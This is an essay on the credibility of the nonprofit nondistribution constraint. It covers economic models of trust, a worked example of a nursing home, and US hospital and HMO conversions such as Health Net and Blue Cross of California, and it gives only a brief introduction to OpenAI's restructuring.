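# The credibility of nonprofit commitments: conversion, weak enforcement and the case of OpenAI

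## What does a nonprofit promise, and why would anyone rely on it?

A nonprofit may earn a profit but may not pay it to the people who control it. Nonprofits dominate hospital care and higher education in the United States, and donors give American charities hundreds of billions of dollars a year. People give to these organisations without being able to trace how the money is used, and rely on them for services whose quality they cannot judge. The standard explanation for this trust is that the people in charge gain little by cheating to produce a profit, because they cannot keep it.

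Yet the law allows value to leave a nonprofit in several ways. The nonprofit may pay its executives market rates, buy from firms its directors own, set up companies with outside investors, and sell its whole business to a for-profit buyer. How far an outsider can rely on the rule on profits depends on how much value can leave in these ways and on who monitors the transactions.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a nonprofit and later put its business into a for-profit arm. In October 2025 that arm became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. A nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation controls the corporation.

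### The rule on profits

Lawyers call the rule the nondistribution constraint. In *Reforming Nonprofit Corporation Law*, the legal scholar Henry Hansmann (1981) defined it as a ban on distributing net earnings to individuals who control the organisation, such as its directors, officers or members. A nonprofit therefore cannot issue ordinary shares, which give their owners both a claim on profits and a vote on control. Without shareholders to choose the board, members sometimes do so, but often the board fills its own vacancies.

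Not every nonprofit is a charity. A social club or trade association can be a nonprofit that serves its own members, whereas a charity has to pursue benefits for somebody other than its leaders (Brakman Reiser, *Charity Law's Essentials*, 2011). Charities that want exemption from federal income tax also accept a second, federal version of the rule, which bars any part of their net earnings from going to the private benefit of an insider. An insider is anyone with real influence over the organisation's money, whatever their title. Courts and tax officials read "net earnings" to cover almost any use of the charity's assets, and any amount of such benefit is grounds for withdrawing the exemption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prohibitions on Private Inurement & Benefit by Tax-Exempt Organizations* (2026).

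This rule leaves a good deal open. A nonprofit hospital can make a $50 million profit in a year without breaking any rule, so long as it keeps the money or spends it on its purpose. It can also pay its chief executive "reasonable" compensation. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, explains in its *Exempt Organizations Technical Guide TG 3-8* (2025) that one test of what is reasonable is whether comparable services would cost as much from an outsider bargaining at arm's length. In *Protection and Regulation of Nonprofits and Charitable Assets*, a chapter of the state attorneys general's own handbook, Carlson and Calder (2018) concede that the law has no bright-line rules on executive pay and that it may be difficult to tell a high salary from a disguised payment of profits.

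Directors may also do business with the nonprofit they govern. Most states have adopted some version of a model statute under which the director must disclose the interest, the deal must be fair to the organisation, and a majority of the directors without a stake must approve it. A nonprofit can also own companies, even very large ones. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, a recent essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, cites the brewer Carlsberg, the furniture chain IKEA and the chocolate maker Hershey, all controlled by foundations or trusts. Such a company can have other investors and pay them profits that the nonprofit itself could not. Finally, a nonprofit may sell its property for what it is worth, including the business it was founded to run, though many states require it to notify the attorney general before it sells significant assets.

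Under each of these permissions, the nonprofit is supposed to get back as much as it gives. The rule stops insiders from taking something for nothing but lets them deal with the nonprofit at a fair price, so much depends on who decides what is fair. Congress set stricter rules for private foundations, which are charities that get their money from a few sources. The Congressional Research Service notes that an insider who sells property to a private foundation or borrows from it generally owes a penalty tax, even if the foundation got full value. For insiders' pay, the tax applies only to the excessive part.

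### Why the rule might earn trust

Hansmann's 1980 article *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* gives the leading economic account of why outsiders rely on the nonprofit form. He calls the underlying problem contract failure, meaning that buyers or donors cannot check what they are getting, so a contract cannot protect them.

Suppose a woman is choosing a nursing home for her father, who is too frail to judge his own care. She could write into the contract that he must receive attentive nursing at night, but she visits on Sundays and has no practical way of finding out whether he does. A home could save $100,000 a year by leaving a night shift short-staffed, and nobody would notice. The owners of a for-profit home could pay themselves that money, which gives them a reason to cut the shift. A nonprofit would have to keep the money in the home. Its managers may still be lazy or incompetent, but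 they lack the owners' reason for giving bad care, so the daughter may sensibly prefer the nonprofit even if she knows nothing else about either home.

The same reasoning applies to donors. Hansmann imagined a profit-seeking relief agency that offers to send a hundred pounds of dried milk to hungry children in Africa for ten dollars. The donor never meets the children and cannot tell whether the milk arrived. Someone who gives to scientific research is in a similar position, because one gift among thousands makes no visible difference to the amount of research done. In each case the donor could not enforce a contract for the specific service, so the nonprofit's charter serves as a broader contract that commits all the organisation's income to that service.

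Hansmann thought this assurance had drawbacks and was incomplete. Managers who cannot share in profits have weaker reasons to control costs or to expand when demand grows, and an organisation that cannot sell shares may struggle to raise capital. He concluded that the nonprofit form has a clear advantage only where contract failure is fairly severe. He also called the constraint "obviously not airtight", adding that the law often defines it poorly, officials often police it poorly, and managers often take advantage. His original theory therefore already depended on how well the constraint binds, and later economists modelled this formally.

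*Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* raises a different kind of objection to the contract failure theory. Nonprofits own breweries and make furniture, and customers can judge a beer without a charitable foundation's assurance. Information has improved even for the services Hansmann's theory was meant to explain. Parents who once had to take a college on trust can now consult rankings and paid advisers, though rankings may not measure what parents want to know. These examples count against contract failure as an explanation of every nonprofit business, but much less against the narrower claim that a ban on taking profits gives people a reason for trust where they cannot check. The essay proposes that a shared purpose can partly take the place of a company's shareholders by keeping managers honest and staff motivated. If that is right, an outsider should care at least as much about whether the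 organisation still holds to its purpose as about where its surplus goes.

### Money and conduct

A nonprofit makes two separate promises, which people who rely on it tend to treat as one. The first is that its wealth will serve its purpose and will not enrich insiders. The second is that it will continue to be run for its stated purpose. The nondistribution constraint directly covers only the first promise, though it indirectly supports the second by removing one motive for breaking it.

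Suppose the nonprofit nursing home is worth $40 million, and its board sells it to a for-profit chain for that amount and puts the money into a foundation that makes grants to projects for the elderly. The board has kept the promise about money, since no director receives any of it. The foundation may even do more good than the home did, but that doesn't help the daughter. Her father now lives in a home whose owners can keep what they save on the night shift, which is the arrangement she chose a nonprofit to avoid.

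A transaction of this kind is a conversion, in which the nonprofit's business passes into for-profit form, either because the organisation changes its legal status or because it sells the business. The typical cases come from health care, where the National Association of Attorneys General defines a conversion as the sale of all or a substantial part of a charity's assets to a for-profit entity. Whether a conversion is lawful depends on how the charitable assets are treated. A model statute in the North Dakota Legislative Council's *Comparison of Model Protection of Charitable Assets Act* (2012) defines these as property "given, received, or held for a charitable purpose". Such property stays dedicated to charity when the organisation changes form. The buyer takes the nursing home free of any charitable duty because the $40 million replaces the home as the charitable asset.

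Federal tax law requires only that an exempt organisation's charter commit its assets, on dissolution, to an exempt purpose, which need not be the original one. State law can be more demanding, as a California case shows. Queen of Angels Hospital, a nonprofit corporation in Los Angeles, had run a hospital since 1927. In 1971 its board leased the hospital to a company for 25 years, with options to extend, for at least $800,000 a year at first and $1 million a year later. It planned to spend much of the rent on clinics that would treat the poor free of charge. The attorney general objected, and in *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977) the California Court of Appeal ruled against the corporation, though it was willing to assume that the clinics were a desirable use of the money. The court's reasoning did not depend on the size of the rent. The charter described a hospital, the corporation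 had always operated one, and it had raised money from the public as one, so it could not give up the hospital and keep its assets.

In the same case, the religious order whose sisters had staffed the hospital claimed $16 million for their past work. The hospital's board settled by promising a pension of $200 a month to every sister in the order over 70, whether or not she had ever worked there. The hospital had already paid everything the order asked for when the sisters did the work. The trial judge found that nobody had been dishonest, but that the claim had no basis and paying it would divert charitable assets. The California Court of Appeal agreed.

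The promise about conduct is usually weaker than *Queen of Angels* suggests, because the decision rests so heavily on the wording of one charter. A corporation formed "to promote the health of the people of Los Angeles" could presumably have leased out its hospital much more easily. Officials also have a reason to hold back. Brakman Reiser calls loyalty to mission "exceedingly difficult to measure and police", and worries that a state which tried would end up dictating what charities are for. On her account, the law bans self-enrichment partly because that ban is practical to enforce, and leaves charities largely to police their missions themselves.

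### Who can complain

Shareholders lose money if a company's board sells the business too cheaply, so they have a reason to object. They also have the means, because they elect the directors and can inspect the company's records. A nonprofit has no shareholders. If its board sells a $40 million nursing home for $25 million, the loss falls on future residents and the public, most of whom will never hear of the sale.

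The law gives the job of overseeing charities to the state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer. The role grew out of English law, under which the attorney general became the main guardian of charitable property. In most states, Carlson and Calder write, only the attorney general can investigate and sue over misused charitable funds or directors who enrich themselves. The attorney general can ask a court to remove directors, put the organisation under a receiver or dissolve it, but has no power to run the charity from day to day.

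The IRS polices the same conduct through the tax system. It grants the exemption, collects an annual return, and can withdraw the exemption from a charity that enriches its insiders. Since 1996 it has also had a milder penalty for insiders of public charities, which are those with broad public support. An insider who takes more from the charity than he or she gives in return owes a tax of 25 per cent of the excess, and a further 200 per cent if the insider does not correct it in time. An executive overpaid by $400,000 would owe $100,000, then another $800,000 for failing to correct the overpayment. Hansmann, writing before that tax existed, doubted that a revenue agency was the right body to police insiders. The work brings in little revenue, and a charity that loses its exemption has less to spend on the people it serves.

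Courts can act only when someone with the right to sue brings a case, and few people have that right. Donors generally cannot sue; one traditional reason is that a gift leaves the giver with no remaining claim. Beneficiaries generally cannot sue either, because judges have feared harassing lawsuits from a large and indefinite group. People with a special stake are an exception, such as the current minister of a church when a trust exists to support its minister. The Supreme Court of California has described those who may object to a disposition of trust property as people with some definite interest in the property, including a trustee. *Queen of Angels* reached court because the hospital and the order sued the attorney general, asking for a ruling that their agreements were valid. A daughter who thinks the board sold her father's nursing home for too little can write to the attorney general,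 but if the office decides not to act, she probably cannot sue on her own.

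## How strictly must the rule bind before it tells outsiders anything?

Two decades after Hansmann made his case in words, the economists Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) put it into a short mathematical model in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*. The model lets us calculate how much money can go to insiders before the case fails. They asked why an entirely selfish person would ever start a nonprofit.

### Why a selfish founder might give up profits

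In the model, a founder first chooses between a nonprofit and a for-profit firm. He then sells one unit of a service, collects the price in advance, and decides afterwards how good the service will be. The customer may notice that it is poor, but she can't sue because no court can verify its quality. One of the paper's examples is a nursing home that gives residents sedatives because quiet residents are cheaper to look after.

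Customers foresee all this and pay according to the quality they expect. The price is P = z − m(q\* − q), where z is what they would pay for service at the full standard q\*, q is the quality they expect, and m is the value they place on each unit of quality. The founder also suffers a personal loss, b, for each unit by which quality falls short of q\*, perhaps through a bad conscience or a damaged reputation. This loss is the same in both kinds of firm.

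The founder of a for-profit firm can take the profit as cash, while the founder of a nonprofit can enjoy it only as perquisites, such as a better office, longer holidays or an easier job. A dollar of perquisites is worth d to him, where d is less than one, because with cash he could have bought the same things or something he liked better.

A for-profit founder improves the service until one more unit of quality would cost him b. A nonprofit founder gets only d from each dollar he saves, so he keeps improving it until one more unit would cost b/d. If d is 0.5, he will pay twice as much for the last unit of quality as a for-profit founder with the same conscience.

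The nursing home from the previous section shows when he benefits from this (the figures are invented). The home costs $300,000 a year to run without a proper night shift and $400,000 with one. The founder would mind the guilt and the harm to his reputation from leaving the shift short-staffed as much as losing $60,000. If he owns a for-profit home, he will cut the shift, because the $100,000 he saves is more than that. Families expect this and pay $500,000 in total. He makes $200,000, which is worth $140,000 to him after subtracting the $60,000 for guilt and reputation.

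If he sets up a nonprofit and d is 0.4, cutting the shift would gain him only $40,000 in perquisites, so he keeps it. To match the $140,000 he would be left with as a for-profit founder, he needs a surplus of $350,000, so families must pay $750,000. The night shift, which costs $100,000, must therefore be worth at least $250,000 to them. In a less lucrative business, it can be worth much less. If families would pay only $400,000 for a home without the shift, a for-profit founder would be left with $40,000, and the nonprofit would be the better choice for him once families pay more than $500,000 for a home with it.

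Glaeser and Shleifer reach the same conclusion in general terms: the nonprofit form suits services whose quality customers care about a lot, and it suits very profitable businesses badly. (Their article prints the formal condition about customers the wrong way round, as Brhlíková and Ortmann (2006), in *The Impact of the Non-distribution Constraint and Its Enforcement on Entrepreneurial Choice*, pointed out.)

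The model also explains why people make unrestricted donations. A gift to a for-profit home makes its owner richer but doesn't change his incentive to cut quality. The founder of a nonprofit enjoys each additional dollar spent on perks such as offices and holidays less than the last, so a larger gift weakens his incentive to cut quality, and quality rises.

### Adding the chance of a conversion

The argument depends on the founder being able to take profits only as perquisites. Glaeser and Shleifer say that nonprofit status works as a commitment only if he cannot convert the firm after collecting the revenue and pocket the profits. They knew that American hospitals were converting, but thought that legal limits on the proceeds made the form "a pretty credible commitment". That was a judgement about the law in 2001, and their equations include neither conversion nor enforcement.

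It takes one line to put them in. The formula below is an illustration and does not come from their article. Let c be the chance that the nonprofit converts, s the part of each dollar that insiders keep in a conversion nobody polices, and p the chance that somebody does police it, in which case they keep nothing. The insider share k, the part of each dollar of surplus that insiders can expect to turn to their own benefit, is then

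k = (1 − c)d + c(1 − p)s

Without a conversion, insiders get the perquisite value d. With one, they get s if they escape policing.

The manager in the earlier example can save $100,000 by cutting the night shift, at a personal cost of $60,000. With d at 0.4 and no prospect of conversion, the insider share, k, is 0.4. He would gain $40,000, less than his cost, so he leaves the shift alone. If the home instead has an even chance of converting, with insiders keeping everything and nobody policing the sale, k rises to 0.7. He now expects to gain $70,000, so he cuts the shift even though the home has not converted.

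Even fairly weak policing restores the restraint. The manager keeps the night nurses once k falls below 0.6, which happens when p exceeds 0.2, meaning that officials block insiders' gains in more than one conversion in five. With no policing, the rule still holds as long as the chance of conversion is below one in three. It also holds if insiders can keep only half of what they take, because k would then be only 0.5 even if conversion were certain.

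More generally, the prospect of conversion weakens the rule only when (1 − p)s is greater than d, which means that insiders expect more from a sale than from their perquisites. Strict policing of sales probably brings k back down only to d, because a manager who sees a well-policed sale coming can use up his perquisites first. The formula leaves this out, so read literally it implies that k would fall below d.

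The value of d may itself be high. Brhlíková and Ortmann extended the original model by letting the value of perquisites depend on enforcement. In their example, a founder values perquisites at 70 cents on the dollar, and the law openly allows him 20 cents' worth. He gets the full 70 cents with no enforcement, 35 cents with moderate enforcement, and only the permitted 20 cents with strict enforcement. At 70 cents, the manager of the nursing home would cut the night shift even without expecting a conversion, so generous pay and perks can do the same damage as a badly policed sale.

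For a yes-or-no decision like the night shift, the rule is strict enough only if k is smaller than the manager's personal cost of cheating divided by the money saved. That ratio was 0.6 in the example. If the same manager, with the same conscience, could save $1 million by cheating, the ratio would be 0.06, and perquisites worth 40 cents on the dollar would be more than enough to make cheating worthwhile. A rule that prevents cheating at a small nursing home may fail when the sums are large, unless the guilt or damage to reputation from cheating grows with them.

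Many decisions are less abrupt, such as trimming the food budget a little or hiring slightly less experienced nurses, and for these even a weak rule does some good. Brhlíková and Ortmann found that quality under weak enforcement is lower than under strict enforcement but still higher than in a for-profit firm. They contrast this with the economist Richard Steinberg's earlier suggestion that weak enforcement would leave only disguised profit-seekers in the field. However, their result requires the founder to lose something. Their model also gives nonprofits a subsidy that makes quality cheaper to provide. Without that subsidy, and with perquisites as good as cash, the two kinds of firm deliver the same quality.

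### Trust comes first and conversion later

Families in the model are at risk because they pay before the founder chooses quality. In a conversion, the gap between the two lasts years or decades. Because the organisation is a nonprofit, donors give to it, customers pay a bit extra, and staff accept lower wages or spend years acquiring skills that only this employer needs. The organisation already has all of this by the time its board considers selling. A family can still move a resident to another home, but a donor can't take the money back and a nurse can't recover ten years of lost wages.

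Conversion also differs from the formula's c in that insiders partly choose it. Suppose the home has built up $4 million in buildings and reserves, and a manager who will keep his job after the sale can arrange to receive 5 per cent. That share (s = 0.05) is far too small to affect how he staffs the night shift, but it gives him $200,000 for supporting the sale, most of it from value that other people contributed. A nonprofit may therefore give good care right up to the day it converts, so good care in the past is weak evidence about whether it will convert.

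Reputation also gives less protection at this point. *Quality, reputation and the choice of organizational form* (Vlassopoulos, 2009) extends the same model to repeated dealings between the founder and customers. A founder who cares enough about future income delivers good quality because he would lose that income if customers learned he had cheated. A founder about to sell and leave has no such income to lose. As the sale approaches, he may have less to lose by cheating and more to gain.

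Outsiders who anticipate this will trust less from the start. In the model, they pay for the quality they expect, so a founder who never intends to convert still gets a lower price if the law would let her. She would be better off if she could give up the option permanently and prove it. Strict rules on conversion can therefore benefit honest founders by reducing the suspicion that lowers their prices.

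A donor's decision to give depends on how strictly they expect officials to police a sale many years later, when somebody else will hold the office. If enforcement weakens in the meantime, new donors can withhold their money, but the nonprofit already holds the earlier gifts.

### Commitments, signals and imitators

The nondistribution constraint works as a commitment by reducing what a founder can gain from cheating, whatever his character. But people often also take nonprofit status as a sign that the founder is the sort of person who would not cheat. Nonprofit status is then a signal, which is informative only if sincere founders find it worth sending and opportunists do not.

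The commitment works by making a manager's reward for cheating too small to outweigh his guilt and the damage to his reputation. A manager who feels no guilt and doesn't care about his reputation will cut the night shift at any k above zero. Outsiders are protected from him only if the nonprofit form keeps him away altogether, which is why the signal is important.

Suppose one nursing home founder always staffs the night shift and another never does. Families can tell the two homes apart only by whether they are nonprofits. They pay a for-profit home $500,000 and a nonprofit home $700,000, because they trust nonprofits. The costs are as before, and the table shows what each founder would get from the home in a year.

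| | For-profit | Nonprofit, k = 0.4 | Nonprofit, k = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere founder | $100,000 | $120,000 | $210,000 |
| Opportunist | $200,000 | $160,000 | $280,000 |

When k is 0.4, the sincere founder does better with a nonprofit and the opportunist does better without one, so families are right to trust the nonprofit. When k is 0.7, both choose the nonprofit form, and families can no longer infer from it which kind of founder is running the home.

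Let π be the profit an opportunist could make openly and T the extra revenue that nonprofit status brings in. Imitation pays if k(π + T) > π, or equivalently if k > π/(π + T). Here that threshold is 0.5. If families trusted nonprofits more and paid an extra $400,000, the threshold would fall to a third, and imitation would pay even at k = 0.4. Greater trust raises the reward for abusing it, so a more trusted form needs a stricter rule.

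Families may eventually notice and pay less. At k = 0.7, imitation stops being worthwhile once the extra revenue has dropped to about $86,000. That is less than the night shift costs, so the honest home can no longer pay its nurses out of the extra revenue.

A rule can also be too strict for this purpose. If k is below one third, the sincere founder in the table would earn more from a for-profit firm. This matters less if she loves the work, and perhaps not at all if everyone already knows her character. Glaeser and Shleifer remark that Mother Teresa could presumably have reassured people while running a for-profit firm. They do not model signalling, but they say that doing so would be easy and that nonprofit status should matter more where people cannot easily recognise a founder's altruism.

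Some evidence suggests that imitators respond to enforcement. Brhlíková and Ortmann report that the number of foundations in the Czech Republic fell from about 5,000 to fewer than 300 after a stricter law in 1998, and they think it very likely that disguised profit-seekers had set up many of them. But the stricter law could also have closed some honest foundations.

A signal also has to reach its audience to work. In *Does Nonprofit Status Signal Quality?*, Malani and David (2008) checked whether American hospitals, nursing homes and child care centres tell customers that they are nonprofits. Fewer than 7.5 per cent of the nonprofits did so in their yellow pages listings and only a quarter on their website home pages, while over a third never mentioned it anywhere on their sites. Malani and David do not call this a disproof, since customers might learn the fact in some other way. But they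 also cite a survey of parents who used nonprofit day care, in which only 56 per cent knew that the centre was a nonprofit and 14 per cent said that this had mattered much in their choice.

Research on nursing homes gives the signal more support. Jones, Propper and Smith (2017), in *Wolves in sheep's clothing*, found that the share of nonprofits fell after American consumers got better information about homes, as would be expected if some homes had used the form to look good while nobody could check. The working-paper version reports that the worst nonprofits were the most likely to leave the sector, which looks a lot like imitators leaving once consumers could identify them. Grabowski and Hirth (2003), in *Competitive spillovers across non-profit and for-profit nursing homes*, found that for-profit homes give better care where nonprofits hold more of the market, and took this to be consistent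 with nonprofit status guiding uninformed consumers.

Nonprofit status can also work as a commitment without working as a signal, or the reverse. Malani and David describe a 2002 study by the economist Chou, who compared nursing home residents with and without relatives to monitor their care. Nonprofits did better than for-profits for the residents without relatives and no better for the rest, as the commitment theory predicts. Yet the residents without relatives did not seem to seek out nonprofits. An older study of Wisconsin homes, *Proprietary, Nonprofit, and Governmental Organization Behavior in Markets with Asymmetric Information*, found that consumers behaved as if nonprofits were more trustworthy, while the homes' conduct suggested that for-profits were. The second pattern is the worrying one, because consumers relied on a promise that the nonprofits weren't keeping.

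### Three conditions, and the case for sincere people

The economists Andreas Ortmann and Mark Schlesinger put the sceptical case most fully in 1997. They identified three conditions that would have to hold for the nondistribution constraint alone to make nonprofits trustworthy. Enjolras summarises these conditions in a later article on voluntary organisations.

One condition, called incentive compatibility, is that the constraint must actually prevent the various ways of misusing the organisation's money. In the formula, k must be low once salaries, perks and the sale are counted. Whether this condition holds is a factual question about law and enforcement, and the contract failure theory mostly assumes that it does. Anheier and Kendall (2000), in *Trust and voluntary organisations*, point out that many countries have no legal equivalent of the constraint.

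Adulteration occurs when other goals displace the organisation's own, and the constraint must be strong enough to prevent it. Those goals can come from imitators or from a manager who takes his reward as an easy life. Glaeser and Shleifer count lower effort among the perquisites, but a manager who doesn't bother to recruit night nurses harms residents as much as one who pockets the nurses' wages. A low k doesn't protect residents from the lazy manager. Adulteration therefore threatens the promise about conduct even where insiders keep the promise about money.

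The remaining condition is called reputational ubiquity. Outsiders rarely see a nonprofit's accounts, so they must rely largely on its reputation for honouring the constraint. This raises the question of why reputation couldn't keep a for-profit firm honest directly. Vlassopoulos gives a partial answer. In his model, a founder who puts enough weight on the future delivers good quality as a for-profit and doesn't need the nonprofit form. In a middle range, the founder is too impatient for reputation alone to ensure good quality, but reputation combined with the nonprofit form can, at least for customers who care a lot about quality. The nonprofit form therefore still has a role, but a smaller one than Hansmann gave it.

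The middle range is likely to be widest for gifts, because donors, unlike customers, can't go elsewhere if they are dissatisfied. Glaeser and Shleifer suggest this is why universities, which are partly funded by donations, are nonprofits and vocational schools are not.

Ortmann and Schlesinger concluded that the trust argument "stands on shaky ground as a general proposition", because it holds only under conditions that nobody had carefully described or tested. This seems right about the general claim, but the conditions may still hold in particular places. The formula suggests looking where the sums are modest, there are few attractive buyers, and officials stop at least some bad sales.

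Defenders of the nonprofit form reply that even a loosely enforced constraint makes a nonprofit a poor place to get rich, so people who mainly want money tend to go elsewhere and those who care about the work remain. The economist Maitreesh Ghatak, in a chapter of *The Nonprofit Sector* (Powell and Bromley, eds., 2020), grants that managers can extract a surplus through salaries and perks, but thinks nonprofits may owe much of their effectiveness to their ability to attract staff committed to a cause. Valentinov (2008), in *The Economics Of The Non-Distribution Constraint*, goes further, arguing that the constraint partly reflects people's enjoyment of the work for its own sake. If so, giving up profits is a smaller sacrifice for them than in the standard model.

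This is a good reply when it comes to daily work. A nurse who took a pay cut to care for the elderly will probably check on the residents at night whatever the value of k. *The efficiency of the non-profit enterprise* presents a theoretical model in which a nonprofit without ideologically committed founders and workers ends up serving its own members at the beneficiaries' expense and does no better than a for-profit firm.

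But the reply relies on the people rather than the rule, and people leave. The founder retires, the board fills its own vacancies, and the successors inherit a reputation they did not earn. The committed staff usually get no vote on a sale, and their low wages have made the business more valuable to a buyer. Even a sincere board may convert the organisation if it believes that the proceeds of a sale would do more good than the nursing home.

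## What happened when nonprofits became for-profit companies?

Using the formula in the previous section requires evidence on how often nonprofits convert, how much insiders keep when they do, and how often officials stop conversions. American health care is the best place to look, because hundreds of nonprofit hospitals and insurers have converted there.

Over the long run, conversions were rare. Between 1970 and 1995, 330 nonprofit hospitals, about 7 per cent of the total, became for-profit, according to figures that the law professor Christopher Frost (2002) cites in *Financing Public Health Through Nonprofit Conversion Foundations*. That rate is below the nursing home manager's threshold of one in three, so the rule on profits would have restrained him even without policing.

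But conversions came in waves. A 1996 article in The American Prospect reported that for-profit businesses acquired or merged with 18 nonprofit hospitals in 1993 and 176 in 1994. Its author helped run the west coast office of Consumers Union, which had fought many of these deals. The shift to for-profit ownership was even faster among health maintenance organisations (HMOs), which provide care through certain doctors and hospitals for a flat fee. In California, for-profit companies' share of the HMO market rose from 16 per cent in 1980 to 65 per cent in 1994. An HMO executive there in the mid-1980s had good reason to expect a conversion.

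Most HMOs had started as nonprofits, but outsiders could learn little about the founders from that, because a 1973 federal law offered grants only to nonprofit HMOs and the states at first banned for-profit ones. By the mid-1980s every state except Minnesota had dropped the ban, and some also let existing nonprofits convert.

### What is a nonprofit worth?

California required a nonprofit HMO converting to a for-profit company to give a public charity an amount equal to the HMO's current value. A nonprofit has no share price, so somebody had to estimate that value. The buyers were often the HMO's own managers, who gained from a low estimate. The table shows four conversions that The American Prospect described. The last column is the first figure divided by the second.

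| Health plan | Price at conversion | Later market value | Price as share of later value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater Delaware Valley (Pennsylvania) | $100,000 in 1984 | $20 million in 1986 | 0.5% |
| PacifiCare (California) | $360,000 in 1984 | $45 million within a year | 0.8% |
| Group Health Plan (St. Louis) | $4 million in 1985 | $40 million in 1986 | 10% |
| FHP (California) | $38 million | $135 million two years later | 28% |

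A campaigner picked these cases. The later values also overstate the loss to charity, because a company can grow or raise new money after it converts. Growth could explain much of the gap at FHP, but it is unlikely to explain the gap at PacifiCare, whose value rose 125-fold in less than a year.

*Health Conversion Foundations* (Garigan, 2004) describes who gained in two of the four cases. Three senior officials of the Pennsylvania HMO bought it for $100,000 and sold it two years later for $20 million. The same owners bought the St. Louis plan and issued themselves shares at 33 cents each. A year later, investors paid $14.28 a share for a quarter of the company.

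The valuation methods made such gains easy. Some regulators counted only tangible property, such as buildings and equipment, although most of an HMO's value can lie in its subscribers, its contracts with doctors and its name. Few regulators asked for competing bids, which would have shown what a buyer was willing to pay. California's attorney general went to court over the price of FHP, but the conversion went through.

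The case of Health Net, then California's second-largest HMO, shows that a price could follow the rules and still be far too low. In 1991 its managers offered to buy it for $108 million, a figure the accounting firm Ernst & Young had calculated under state guidelines. *Health Net’s Plan to Shed Nonprofit Status Under Fire*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that the HMO had earned $42.6 million the year before, so the offer equaled about two and a half years' profit. The managers would not have needed their own money, because Health Net would pay $15 million at once and the other $93 million over 15 years out of its own earnings, or $6.2 million a year before interest.

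They had an argument for converting and for a low price. Health Net had lost $60 million in 1987 and 1988, which used up two-thirds of its cash reserves. As a nonprofit, it could not sell shares to rebuild them. Its chairman, Roger Greaves, said he did not want to go through that again without somewhere to turn for money.

Consumers Union objected, the state rejected the valuation, and rival companies started bidding. Health Net rejected the outside bids but had to raise its own offer to $300 million in cash plus 80 per cent of the shares in the new company. The cash and shares went to a new charity, the California Wellness Foundation. By 1996 the foundation's assets were worth between $800 million and $900 million, which The American Prospect calculated was at least eight times the first offer.

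The shares mattered because they made the charity less dependent on an accurate valuation. Suppose an HMO is worth $1 billion, but the state values it at $300 million. If the charity gets only $300 million in cash, it loses $700 million. If the company pays that cash and also gives the charity 80 per cent of its shares, the charity gets $860 million, because the company is still worth $700 million after the payment.

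Insiders still made large gains. In 1992, 33 Health Net executives bought the remaining 20 per cent of the shares for $1.5 million, and by April 1996 these were worth about $315 million. Greaves's own $300,000 investment had grown to $31 million. The executives held roughly a quarter of the combined value of their shares and the foundation's assets. That quarter is a rough estimate of s, the fraction of each dollar that insiders keep in a conversion, although some of it was presumably a reward for running the company well for four years.

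A quarter of a dollar is less than the 40 cents that a dollar of perquisites was worth to the nursing home manager, so in the model the prospect of such a deal would not worsen daily care. But $315 million comes to more than $9 million per executive, a strong reason to want the deal. That was the result even after officials had intervened in the conversion, and campaigners counted it as a victory.

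### Blue Cross of California

The nonprofit insurer Blue Cross of California tried to avoid paying anything. It proposed what it called a restructuring, in which a new company, WellPoint Health Networks, would take over about 90 per cent of its assets and sell some shares to the public. The nonprofit would continue to exist and hold most of the stock. Blue Cross argued that it was therefore not converting and had no duty to endow a charity. The plan also included generous stock options for senior executives. California's Department of Corporations, which regulated HMOs, approved the plan in December 1992.

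The approved plan technically kept the promise about money, because the nonprofit still owned 80 per cent of WellPoint. But nothing obliged the nonprofit to spend that wealth on anyone outside the business. Phil Isenberg, who chaired a committee in the state legislature, negotiated a commitment to give away at least $5 million a year for 20 years, or $100 million in all.

The outcome changed because there was a new corporations commissioner, Gary Mendoza. In August 1993 he asked Blue Cross how it planned to meet its charitable obligations, and by the following May he had told it that its answers were inadequate. Consumer groups, doctors, nurses and unions joined in pressing the company. Blue Cross then offered to put all the nonprofit's assets into a foundation, but Blue Cross's existing directors would run it, and it could spend money on election campaigns and on research useful to the for-profit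 business.

The final settlement created two foundations with a combined $3.3 billion, 33 times what Isenberg had obtained. New, independent members held a majority on one foundation's board, and former Blue Cross directors held a majority on the other's. But the second foundation's charter banned lobbying and set strict conflict-of-interest rules, which the directors could not change without the attorney general's consent. The foundations were to give away at least $150 million in 1996.

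Campaigners remained unhappy about the people in charge. Consumer Watchdog, a California advocacy group, complained that the California HealthCare Foundation, whose leaders included former Blue Cross directors, made one of its first grants to the HMOs' trade association and later gave $75,000 to PacifiCare. Even when a charity receives the full price of a conversion, the insiders who arranged the deal may still decide how the charity spends the money.

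Donors and subscribers could not have predicted any of this from the law. The statutes did not change between 1992, when the state approved the plan, which included no foundation, and 1994, when Mendoza rejected it. The chance of policing, p in the formula, depended on who held Mendoza's office.

### What the conversion laws changed

Most states already applied the doctrine of cy pres (Norman French for "as near as possible") to the proceeds. It requires that the assets of a charity that can no longer pursue its original purpose go to a similar purpose. In practice, this usually meant endowing a new health foundation. But officials had no way to apply the doctrine before the deal closed.

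Kentucky's Blue Cross plan merged with Anthem, an insurance company, in 1993. No statute gave the attorney general a say beforehand, so he had to sue afterwards, and the state eventually settled for $45 million. Frost, who was special counsel to the attorney general in that case, describes the tools for such lawsuits as antiquated. By the time a state sues, the buyer has already combined the two businesses, and a judge is unlikely to separate them.

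Many states therefore passed conversion statutes in the 1990s. These generally require the parties to notify the attorney general in advance and wait for approval. Delay now holds up the buyer, whereas before it weakened the position of an attorney general who had to sue after the conversion. California passed its own statute for HMOs in 1995, modeled on the Blue Cross settlement.

State oversight of these sales was uneven. In 1998, the foundation that owned Davies Medical Center, a small nonprofit hospital in San Francisco, sold it for $29 million. California's attorney general did not begin reviewing hospital sales routinely until two years later. Garigan reports that the foundation paid the hospital's chief, Gregory Monardo, $3.5 million that year, or 12 per cent of the sale price. Two trustees said they could not remember voting on the payment.

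Legislatures could also weaken the rule. Georgia passed a law in 1995 that made it easier for its Blue Cross plan to convert and to argue that it owed the public nothing. Virginia let its plan, Trigon, convert in return for $175 million to help fill a gap in the state's education budget. No independent valuation supported that amount. Blue Cross plans in Colorado, Maine and New Jersey sought friendlier laws before they tried to convert. An insider who wants to keep more of the proceeds can therefore try to change the law before converting.

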